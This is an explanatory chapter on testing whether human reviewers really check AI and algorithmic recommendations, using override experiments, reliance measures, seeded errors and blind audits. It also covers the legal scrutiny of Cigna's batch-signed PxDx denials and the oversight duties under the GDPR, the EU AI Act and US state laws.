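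Cancelling some overrides at random is the most direct way to learn whether they help. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. An algorithm sets discounts, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace them with deeper ones. The managers know about new fashions that the algorithm can't yet detect, but they set the same discount for every country, while the algorithm adjusts discounts for each one.

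The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides that were predicted to be poor, based on the profit margins expected at the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. This reduced revenue and had no clear effect on profit. Overrides that were predicted to be good raised profits, so blocking every override removed useful decisions along with harmful ones.

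*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes a similar division at a car parts retailer. Managers' overrides reduced profit overall, but the managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining products. This may be because a growing product has a short sales history for software to learn from.

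More overriding is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. In some of these workplaces, staff improved on the software when they had relevant information that it lacked, and made things worse when they relied on impressions that predicted little. If a manager demanded an override rate of 5% instead of 3%, Omar could quickly reach it by rejecting more recommendations, whether or not they were wrong.

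It is uncertain how far these results apply to checking invoices or drafts. Hiring tests, bail scores and price algorithms make predictions, and even a good prediction often turns out wrong. A clerk who overrides the AI's approval of an invoice because the total doesn't match the purchase order can point to the error. If she has looked at the evidence, her overrides should be right more often than a judge's guess about how a stranger will behave.

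### Facts that give the approval rate meaning

To find out what a 97% approval rate means, a company can start with the overrides. There are only 30 in 1,000 items, so rechecking all of them is cheap. Nora's would all turn out to be right, while only five of Luis's would. But a reviewer who objects only to the most blatant errors will also have a perfect record on overrides, so the company must check some approved items too. Together the two checks give the catch rate:

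catch rate = right overrides ÷ (right overrides + errors among approved items)

Nora correctly overrode 30 of the AI's errors and missed 20 among her 970 approvals, so she caught 60% of them. Luis correctly overrode five and missed 45, so he caught 10%. The company doesn't need to know the AI's error rate in advance, because it can add the caught and missed errors to get the total. In practice, it would estimate the missed errors from a sample of approvals, so the percentages would be less exact.

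The table shows how such facts would change the interpretation of 97% approval in a queue where 5% of recommendations are wrong.

| Extra fact | Supports good review | Supports rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of overrides that were right | Most of them | About 5%, as if the reviewer had picked items at random |
| Errors among approved items | Close to 2%, the lowest possible | About 5%, the same as before review |
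| Time and documents opened | Enough time to read the necessary material, and the relevant records opened | Repeated approvals too fast for anyone to have read it |

No single row is conclusive. Omar could leave each invoice open for five minutes without checking it, and a careful clerk will miss errors like the $45,000 invoice if her screen doesn't show the procurement policy. Her catch rate for that kind of error will be zero, the same as Omar's if he approves the invoice. The company has reason to worry about both results, but only Omar is rubber-stamping. It can tell the difference by adding the policy to the screen and seeing whose decisions change.

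If the AI makes hardly any errors, rechecking finished work can't show whether a reviewer catches them. A company might find nothing wrong in 1,000 approved invoices and still not know whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad one.

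## Testing whether a review step catches errors

To learn whether a clerk would stop a bad invoice, a company has to see how she handles recommendations it knows are wrong. The easiest tests use only what the software already logs. Better tests require more work to establish the right answers, and the strongest compares reviewed items with similar items that nobody reviewed.

Logs of approvals and review times can show that a review step has failed, but they can't confirm that it works. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is fair if the run of approvals is long enough. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are all correct is 36%, so 20 straight approvals prove little. For 100 in a row, the chance is 0.6%.

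### Agreement when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Researchers have several ways to judge whether people accept too many of an AI system's suggestions. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, mention two that need no record of what the person would have decided alone. The first is whether people accept suggestions more often than the AI is right, and the second is whether they accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones.

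Three invoice reviewers, Nora, Luis and Omar, each approved 97% of a queue in which 95% of the AI's recommendations were right. Comparing their approval rates with the AI's accuracy makes all three appear to accept too much, even though Nora caught as many errors as anyone with her approval rate could. Comparing how often they accept wrong and correct recommendations clears all three, even Omar, who rejects invoices at random and so accepts both equally often. It is more informative than either comparison to report separately how often each reviewer accepts wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

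Those are two of the measures commonly used in 2026. The table lists the main ones and what an organisation must know to calculate each.

| Measure | Calculation | Needs her first judgement | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | No | No |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | Yes | No |
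| Over-reliance (1 − *d*) | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | No | Yes |
| Under-reliance (*f*) | Correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Times she switched to the right answer ÷ times she was wrong at first and the AI was right | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Times she kept the right answer ÷ times she was right at first and the AI was wrong | Yes | Yes |

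Comparing a reviewer's judgements before and after she sees the AI's recommendation shows whether the AI changed her mind or she already agreed with it. The correct answer is also needed to tell whether a change was an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded a first judgement. But 20 of the 22 also used people without expertise in the task, so those experiments provide little evidence of what scores to expect from experienced staff.

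In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues calculated a larger set of measures for four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Final agreement with the AI ranged from 71% to 81%, but the share of those agreements that were wrong ranged from 4% to 27%. Orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays agreed with the AI in 72% of cases, and 4% of those agreements were wrong. Medical staff reading heart traces agreed in 79% of cases, and 27% of those agreements were wrong. The heart-trace task was harder for both the AI, which was right 70% of the time, and the staff, who were right 56% of the time on their own.

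Radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI 71% of the time, about as often as orthopaedists did. When a radiologist's diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was correct, the odds of keeping the wrong diagnosis were about seven times the odds of switching to the correct one. For the orthopaedists, the ratio was 0.2, though there were only seven of them and they read 12 images each. A manager could not tell from the agreement rates that the radiologists were ignoring correct advice.

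The relative measures leave out every case in which the reviewer and the AI were both wrong at first. Suppose a clerk receives 50 wrong recommendations, would have decided only ten of those cases correctly on her own, and keeps her own answer in all ten. Her relative self-reliance is 100%, but if she accepts the other 40 recommendations, her catch rate is 20%. Relative self-reliance measures how often she rejects wrong advice in cases she would have got right alone, so an employer also needs to know how common those cases are.

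Asking for a first judgement on every item also takes time and changes the review step itself. An office could ask for one on a small random sample, or test its clerks on old invoices whose correct answers it now knows. Clerks who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, which is the main reason to hide the test in their ordinary work.

### Planting errors in the queue

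A seeded error is a known error placed in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. Their software projects stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto the images of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners see a message when they find a projected item, miss one, or raise an alarm when the system projected nothing.

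For an office that reviews invoices, a seeding procedure could look like this:

1. List the errors that past audits and complaints have turned up, and choose the types that do real harm, such as a duplicate invoice, a changed bank account or a missing procurement review.
2. Build each test item from a real past invoice and change everything that a natural error would change. The evidence against the recommendation must be somewhere the clerk could find it. Add some correct test items as well, to measure false alarms.
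3. Choose the positions at random before the work begins, and send the items through the usual channel without announcing them.
4. Have the software block payment of every test item whatever the clerk decides, and try out the block before using it.
5. Record what she objected to as well as whether she objected. If she rejects an invoice over its date and never notices the changed bank account, she hasn't caught the error.
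6. Score each type of error separately.

The planted errors should include omissions, even though they are awkward to make. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An overall score of 71% would not have revealed this pattern. Human reviewers also have difficulty spotting omissions when every remaining sentence in a draft is true.

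Keeping the tests unannounced takes some organisation. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory, sends test samples to its toxicology section in the same way as real evidence, so analysts don't know which cases are tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that this depends on case managers, who act as intermediaries between the analysts and whoever requested the work. The laboratory didn't need a much larger budget, but it has its own quality division, which many smaller laboratories lack. An office without case managers could have its software team add test items to the real ones, as long as that team doesn't also review them.

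If the office tests reviewers with an altered live invoice instead of a copy of an old one, it needs to block the altered version and then have the original properly reviewed. Similarly, airports remove the projected image of a weapon once the screener has responded to it, and she then has to inspect the same bag again.

What the test measures depends on where the error is planted. If software screens invoices and passes only the doubtful ones to clerks, an error planted in a clerk's queue tests only the clerk, while one added before the screening tests the whole process, including whether the invoice reaches a clerk. For companies whose AI agents do research, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the whole process by the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

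### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a clerk catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate (using the Wilson method) runs from about 39% to 78%, so she may miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. A colleague who caught 16 of 20 might be no better.

If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. Halving its width again would take about 400 seeded errors. Scoring each error type separately widens the intervals, because 100 errors spread evenly over four types leave only 25 of each. Catching 15 of 25 gives an interval of 41% to 77%. Small samples are still useful when the result is extreme. If she catches none of ten missing procurement reviews, her catch rate for that error is very unlikely to be above 26%.

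A clerk who reviews 50 invoices a day, one of them with a planted error, needs 100 working days to produce 100 results. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but people tend to catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is more common. The catch rate measured with planted errors in the queue may therefore be higher than the rate without them, which is a reason to keep planting errors after the test ends.

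An office that wants to test the review step rather than any one person can pool results from its staff. Ten clerks with ten seeded errors each give 100 results in a couple of weeks. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval above because some clerks are better than others at catching errors.

Ranking individuals takes far more data. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They calculated how many images each screener needed to see before at least 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That number rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because most screeners were by then finding nearly all the images and their scores had bunched together. Buser and colleagues recommend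 replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

### Objections to seeded errors

Artificial errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, a long-standing concern in aviation. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, set out a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test whether projected threats were as realistic as actual ones.

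Buser and colleagues checked the airport's scores against covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for projected images. But screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. A seeded catch rate therefore seems better suited to comparing screens, months or large groups of staff than to estimating how many natural errors get through.

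Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on errors seeded from an independent source. If she misses 60% of the AI's errors and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2. Ghanem reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots. It could equally mean that the seeded errors were too obvious, so the ratio is most useful when both sets are similarly difficult. Calculating it also requires an audit to find the AI's errors that she missed.

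Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A clerk might notice that seeded invoices always come from the same three suppliers, and then watch for those. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied how much such clues matter by giving 83 screeners 600 projected images. About one in six projected images at the airport they studied looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that without these misalignments, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

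So recognisable fakes made little difference there, but easy placements mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images with few other objects around the weapon, detection fell by about ten percentage points. An invoice test would have the same problem if it planted wrong totals on one-line invoices when most natural errors occur on long ones.

In Houston, analysts completed about 900 test samples between 2015 and 2018 and identified only 51 of them as tests. Ghanem advises keeping test items secret and rotating them. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but detection still rose over time. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

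Immediate feedback can also mislead people. Screeners who encounter only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system projected nothing onto it. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests alongside projected images.

Seeding can damage trust if staff feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. The employer can tell them that tests happen, and why, without revealing which items are tests. The screeners at the European airport knew they were being monitored, and their scores were still informative. How the employer uses the scores probably matters more. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results. For decisions like these, Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between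 screeners. In the last half-year of their data, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to meet that standard. Disciplining a clerk for catching only 12 of 20 seeded errors would be unfair as well as unpopular. If all the clerks miss the same type of error, the screen they work from is more likely to be the cause than any one of them.

### Blind audits of approved items

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to include. To find other kinds, an organisation can have someone recheck a random sample of finished items without knowing what the first reviewer decided. In the firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a second analyst likewise examines the evidence without knowing the first one's findings.

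If the sample contains only approved invoices, the auditor knows that the clerk approved every one. The office should mix in some overridden invoices, remove the clerk's changes and count the two groups separately afterwards. Ideally the auditor works from the original documents and doesn't see the AI's recommendation until she has reached her own answer. She also needs access to policies that weren't on the clerk's screen, because without them she will approve the $45,000 invoice, as the clerk did.

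Often the audit finds nothing, and the question is how reassuring that is. If a share *x* of approved items is wrong, the chance that *k* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *x*)^*k*. The error rate at which this chance falls to 5% is the highest rate that fits the result with 95% confidence:

*x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3/*k*

This is the "rule of three". The 3 closely approximates the natural logarithm of 20. By this rule, showing that an error rate is below *x* takes about 3/*x* audits without a single error.

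If an auditor finds no errors in 140 approved items, the upper limit on the error rate among approved items is about 2.1%. Finding one error among the 140 raises the limit to 3.3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 items with no errors. Lijo calculates that 352 error-free drafts would be needed to establish an error rate below 0.85%, the level at which checking stopped being worthwhile in his example.

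The rule assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she notices only 80% of them, 140 clean audits put an upper limit of about 2.6% on the error rate. The office can estimate her catch rate by seeding errors in the audit sample too. The result applies only to the kind of work it came from, so the office has to start again when it gets a new version of the AI system or its mix of suppliers changes.

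If an audit of a reviewer's approvals finds no errors, the result can be combined with the AI's error rate to estimate the minimum share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose the AI's error rate is 5% and a clerk approves 95% of invoices. If an audit of 140 of her approvals finds no errors, the errors she misses make up at most about 2% of all invoices, so she catches at least about 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same audit result means she could be catching none of them.

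When the audit finds errors, the office can combine them with the correct overrides to estimate the catch rate. Nora made 30 correct overrides and approved 970 invoices. If an auditor checks 140 of the approved invoices and finds three errors, that suggests about 21 errors in all 970, so Nora caught 30 of about 51, or 59%. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, its interval is wide, from 34% to 81%. An audit of this size is about as precise as a test with 20 seeded errors, but has the advantage of using natural ones.

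Audits become more useful over time if good records are kept. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record, for each AI-generated output, what kind of review it had, how much an AI helped with the review, which defects were found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before release or afterwards. An accounts department that kept similar records might learn that its clerks catch most wrong totals at review but discover missing approvals only when a supplier or an auditor asks.

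### Comparing review with no review

A review step can catch many errors and still not be worth having. A bank's own checks might stop duplicate payments anyway, and reviewers might introduce errors into correct items or delay urgent ones. The most direct test is to randomly send some items to review and others straight through, then have both groups audited by people who don't know which items were reviewed. Zalando's experiment with blocked price overrides worked on a similar principle.

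Lijo recommends auditing both groups in this way when comparing work done with and without AI, and reports the time saved and the number of extra errors that escape. The same approach works for a review step. If review takes six minutes per invoice, including corrections, and leaves three fewer errors per 100 invoices, avoiding each error takes 200 minutes of review. The review is worthwhile if an escaped error would take longer than that to fix.

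The company can avoid paying wrong invoices during the experiment by holding the unreviewed invoices until the auditor has checked them, but then it won't learn whether the bank would have stopped payment of the wrong ones.

A trial comparing reviewed and unreviewed invoices needs a large sample. If review cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, the trial needs about 600 invoices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per invoice, auditing all 1,200 would take 40 hours. If review cuts the rate from 1% to 0.4%, each group needs about 3,000 invoices. Such a trial makes sense when a company is deciding whether to keep reviewing a large stream of routine items. For a rare, serious error, it would have to run so long that seeded errors are a more practical test.

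### Indicators and how people can game them

Any of these numbers can mislead once someone's pay or reputation depends on it, and managers have as much opportunity to distort them as reviewers do.

| Indicator | What it shows | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The most errors the reviewer can have caught, if the AI's error rate is known | Reword or reject harmless items |
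| Review time | Whether she had time to read the material | Leave items open on the screen |
| Catch and false alarm rates on a test set | How well she tells right from wrong when she knows it is a test | Share the answers, or choose easy items |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Whether she changes her mind when she should | Enter a careless first judgement and then "correct" it |
| Seeded catch rate, by type | Whether she notices the errors that someone thought to plant | Learn to recognise the test items, or plant obvious errors |
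| Errors found in blind audits | How many natural errors still escape | Pick easy items for the sample, or a lenient auditor |
| Reviewed compared with unreviewed items | What the review step changes, and at what cost | Send easier items to review, or stop the trial when the result looks good |

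## How regulators and courts judge quick approvals

A company can test its own review step with planted errors and audits, but a regulator or court usually gets involved after a complaint and has to rely on existing records. It may also ask whether a person really made the decision, which can't be determined from a catch rate. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the American health insurer Cigna and a system much simpler than most AI.

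### Batch denials at Cigna

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a patient's test doesn't match the diagnosis on the bill, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary. A Cigna doctor, called a medical director, then signs the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

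Internal documents seen by the reporters recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

At Cigna, approving the system's recommendation meant confirming a denial, so a missed error left a patient with a bill that Cigna should have paid. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals would reveal few of the wrong denials. The 300,000 figure doesn't identify the wrong denials either,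 and it leaves out any cases a medical director refused to sign.

The quick signatures probably reflected the cost of review rather than inattention. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If those figures are right, a proper review of each claim would have cost more than it saved.

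Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it involves no machine learning.

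In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

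### The California class action

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that Cigna broke the law.

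| Claim by the six patients | Result in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna owes them benefits under their plans | Dismissed for all six | They hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Cigna breached its duties under federal benefits law by letting PxDx decide | Survived for three | The plans allegedly promised a decision by a medical director |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Survived for two | State law allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary |

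Cigna argued that it had kept the promise in its plans because doctors used the system. The judge rejected this, finding that the plans' wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the state-law claim, he added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm, but he didn't say how much time would be enough.

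The patients did not show in their pleadings that Cigna owed them money, but some could still argue that no doctor had properly decided their claims. One remedy they want is an order changing how Cigna handles claims, which wouldn't require proof that any particular denial was wrong. A company can therefore be sued over its review step even if most of the resulting decisions were right.

Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefits displaces the California rule. The judge disagreed because the rule regulates insurance, which federal law leaves to the states. If other courts agree, states will have some freedom to decide who must review a denial.

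The patients chose not to amend their complaint. Only two of them, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, appear as plaintiffs in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

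Cigna opposes a class action, arguing that each service has its own coverage policy and that some patients appealed while others didn't. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, its written opposition is due on 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 15 March, so a decision on the class is unlikely before spring. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two share many documents and witnesses.

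### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for people who consent. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

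A court may treat a decision as automated even when a human reviewer has real authority to change it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a ruling by the EU's highest court about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. They read the ruling as depending on whether the automated score was decisive for the bank's final decision on a loan, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They also warn that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision.

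Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that select job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

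The two laws also cover different systems. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring software probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, and a fixed list like the one in PxDx might not either. The GDPR applies to automated decisions about people whether or not they involve AI. A company could comply with both articles of the Act and still make what the GDPR treats as an automated decision, if the reviewer merely follows the output.

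### What American states require

Under the California law in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care as medically unnecessary. An amendment in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from making such denials and requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The Cigna denials were made in 2022, before the amendment.

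Arizona's HB 2175, signed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial for lack of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, so the rule covers recommendations from nurses as well as from software.

Maryland requires insurers' doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly under group plans that employers buy. When a ProPublica reporter described PxDx to the state's insurance regulator, the regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. The regulator was not announcing the result of an investigation.

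| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidance | Power to change the decision | Yes | All the relevant data | Not stated | No |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Not stated | Oversight must be effective, but no measure is given |
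| California's rule on medical denials | Only a licensed professional may deny | In the specific clinical issues | Medical history and individual circumstances, since 2025 | Not stated | No |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial | Independent medical judgement | Implied by individual review | Not stated | No |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a required override rate. The AI Act comes closest. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, it requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

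Fixed minimum review times would suit some tasks badly and be easy to game, but a duty to consider certain information indirectly requires enough time to do so. If the law requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, an approval too quick for her to have read it is evidence of a breach. Cigna and its critics therefore disagree partly about whether the doctors had to read a patient's file, which takes minutes, or only compare two codes, which takes a moment.

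### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS gives a fuller account of what a reviewer needs, though it says its paper is not a legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene, and she must have the information to evaluate its output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. The last condition means that she is trying to prevent harm rather than, for example, meet a quota.

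The EDPS also calls for reviewers to have enough time but gives no figure, because some tasks take longer than others. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photo shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

Two of its examples show how an employer can give reviewers formal authority but keep them from using it. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many staff processed notices without checking them properly.

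The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular outside audits that cover training, workload and workplace culture as well as the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS says raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement. The figure is a good reason to investigate, but it is hard to interpret without the system's error rate.

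### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act's rule on automation bias concerns a reviewer's awareness, which others can't observe directly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not meet the rule just by mentioning the bias in the manual. They say the provider has to find out whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Requiring awareness may not be enough either. A reviewer could know that the AI makes mistakes, which would satisfy the wording of the rule, and still approve those mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests.

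The Act places the awareness duty on the provider, who designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how quickly a reviewer must clear cases and whether she gets into trouble for objecting. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read that way, although it doesn't mention automation bias.

Someone then has to prove that automation bias occurred. A single wrong approval rarely proves it, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Researchers normally compare many decisions under controlled conditions, but recreating a workplace for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions reviewers received and check time stamps for signs of inattention. If the organisation has tested its reviewers with seeded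 errors, the results would be better evidence.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. But the gap is a single person, and a reviewer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. If she approves it, one can't infer from the percentage alone that she deferred to the software.

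Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will protect themselves by making reviewers too suspicious, for example by expressing doubt about every output. Reviewers would then override correct recommendations more often, which would harm the employer and perhaps the people affected. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to trust it too little.

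### What a review log can prove

A commentary published by Mondaq distinguishes between a policy that promises human review, the working arrangements that make it happen, and the evidence that it happened in a particular case. An approval record is part of that evidence, but it may not show what information the reviewer had, whether she evaluated the case independently, or why she agreed.

Suppose a patient disputes a denied claim, and the insurer produces a log with the reviewer's name, the time and her approval of the denial.

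| Question in the dispute | What the log can show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did a qualified person approve? | Whose account gave the approval | Her licence and training, and proof that she was the one using the account |
| Did she read the file? | That she couldn't have, if the whole session was too short | A record of the documents she opened |
| Did she have the necessary information? | Nothing | A copy of what the screen displayed and the policy in force that day |
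| Was she free to object? | That she sometimes did, if it includes overrides | Her targets, her instructions and what happened when colleagues objected |
| Was the denial correct? | Nothing | A fresh review of the case |

The log is more useful if reviewers type a reason when they decide, particularly one that mentions a fact that wasn't in the AI's explanation, though a reason copied from the recommendation adds very little.

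The absence of records also affected the outcome of the Cigna case. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for their insurance claims. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but offered no evidence, so the judge accepted that PxDx hadn't reviewed their insurance claims. That conclusion depends on Cigna's records being accurate.

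Rentsch said he learned about PxDx from the 2023 article, but his own complaint described a 2016 denial letter that mentioned it. The judge therefore ruled that his state-law claim was too late, but allowed his claim for breach of duty under federal law to continue. In its later answer, Cigna denied having sent him the letter he described.

Records kept for one purpose can become evidence for another. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each had handled, and ProPublica used those figures to report the scale of the denials. An employer that logs only speed and volume may later be able to show in detail how fast its staff worked, but not what they checked.

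A fuller record can also protect the reviewer. The EDPS warns against blaming the operator for failures in the design of the system or the organisation. If the company pays the $45,000 invoice without the required procurement review, the log will show the clerk's name next to the approval. A saved copy of her screen would show that the company never gave her the policy she needed.
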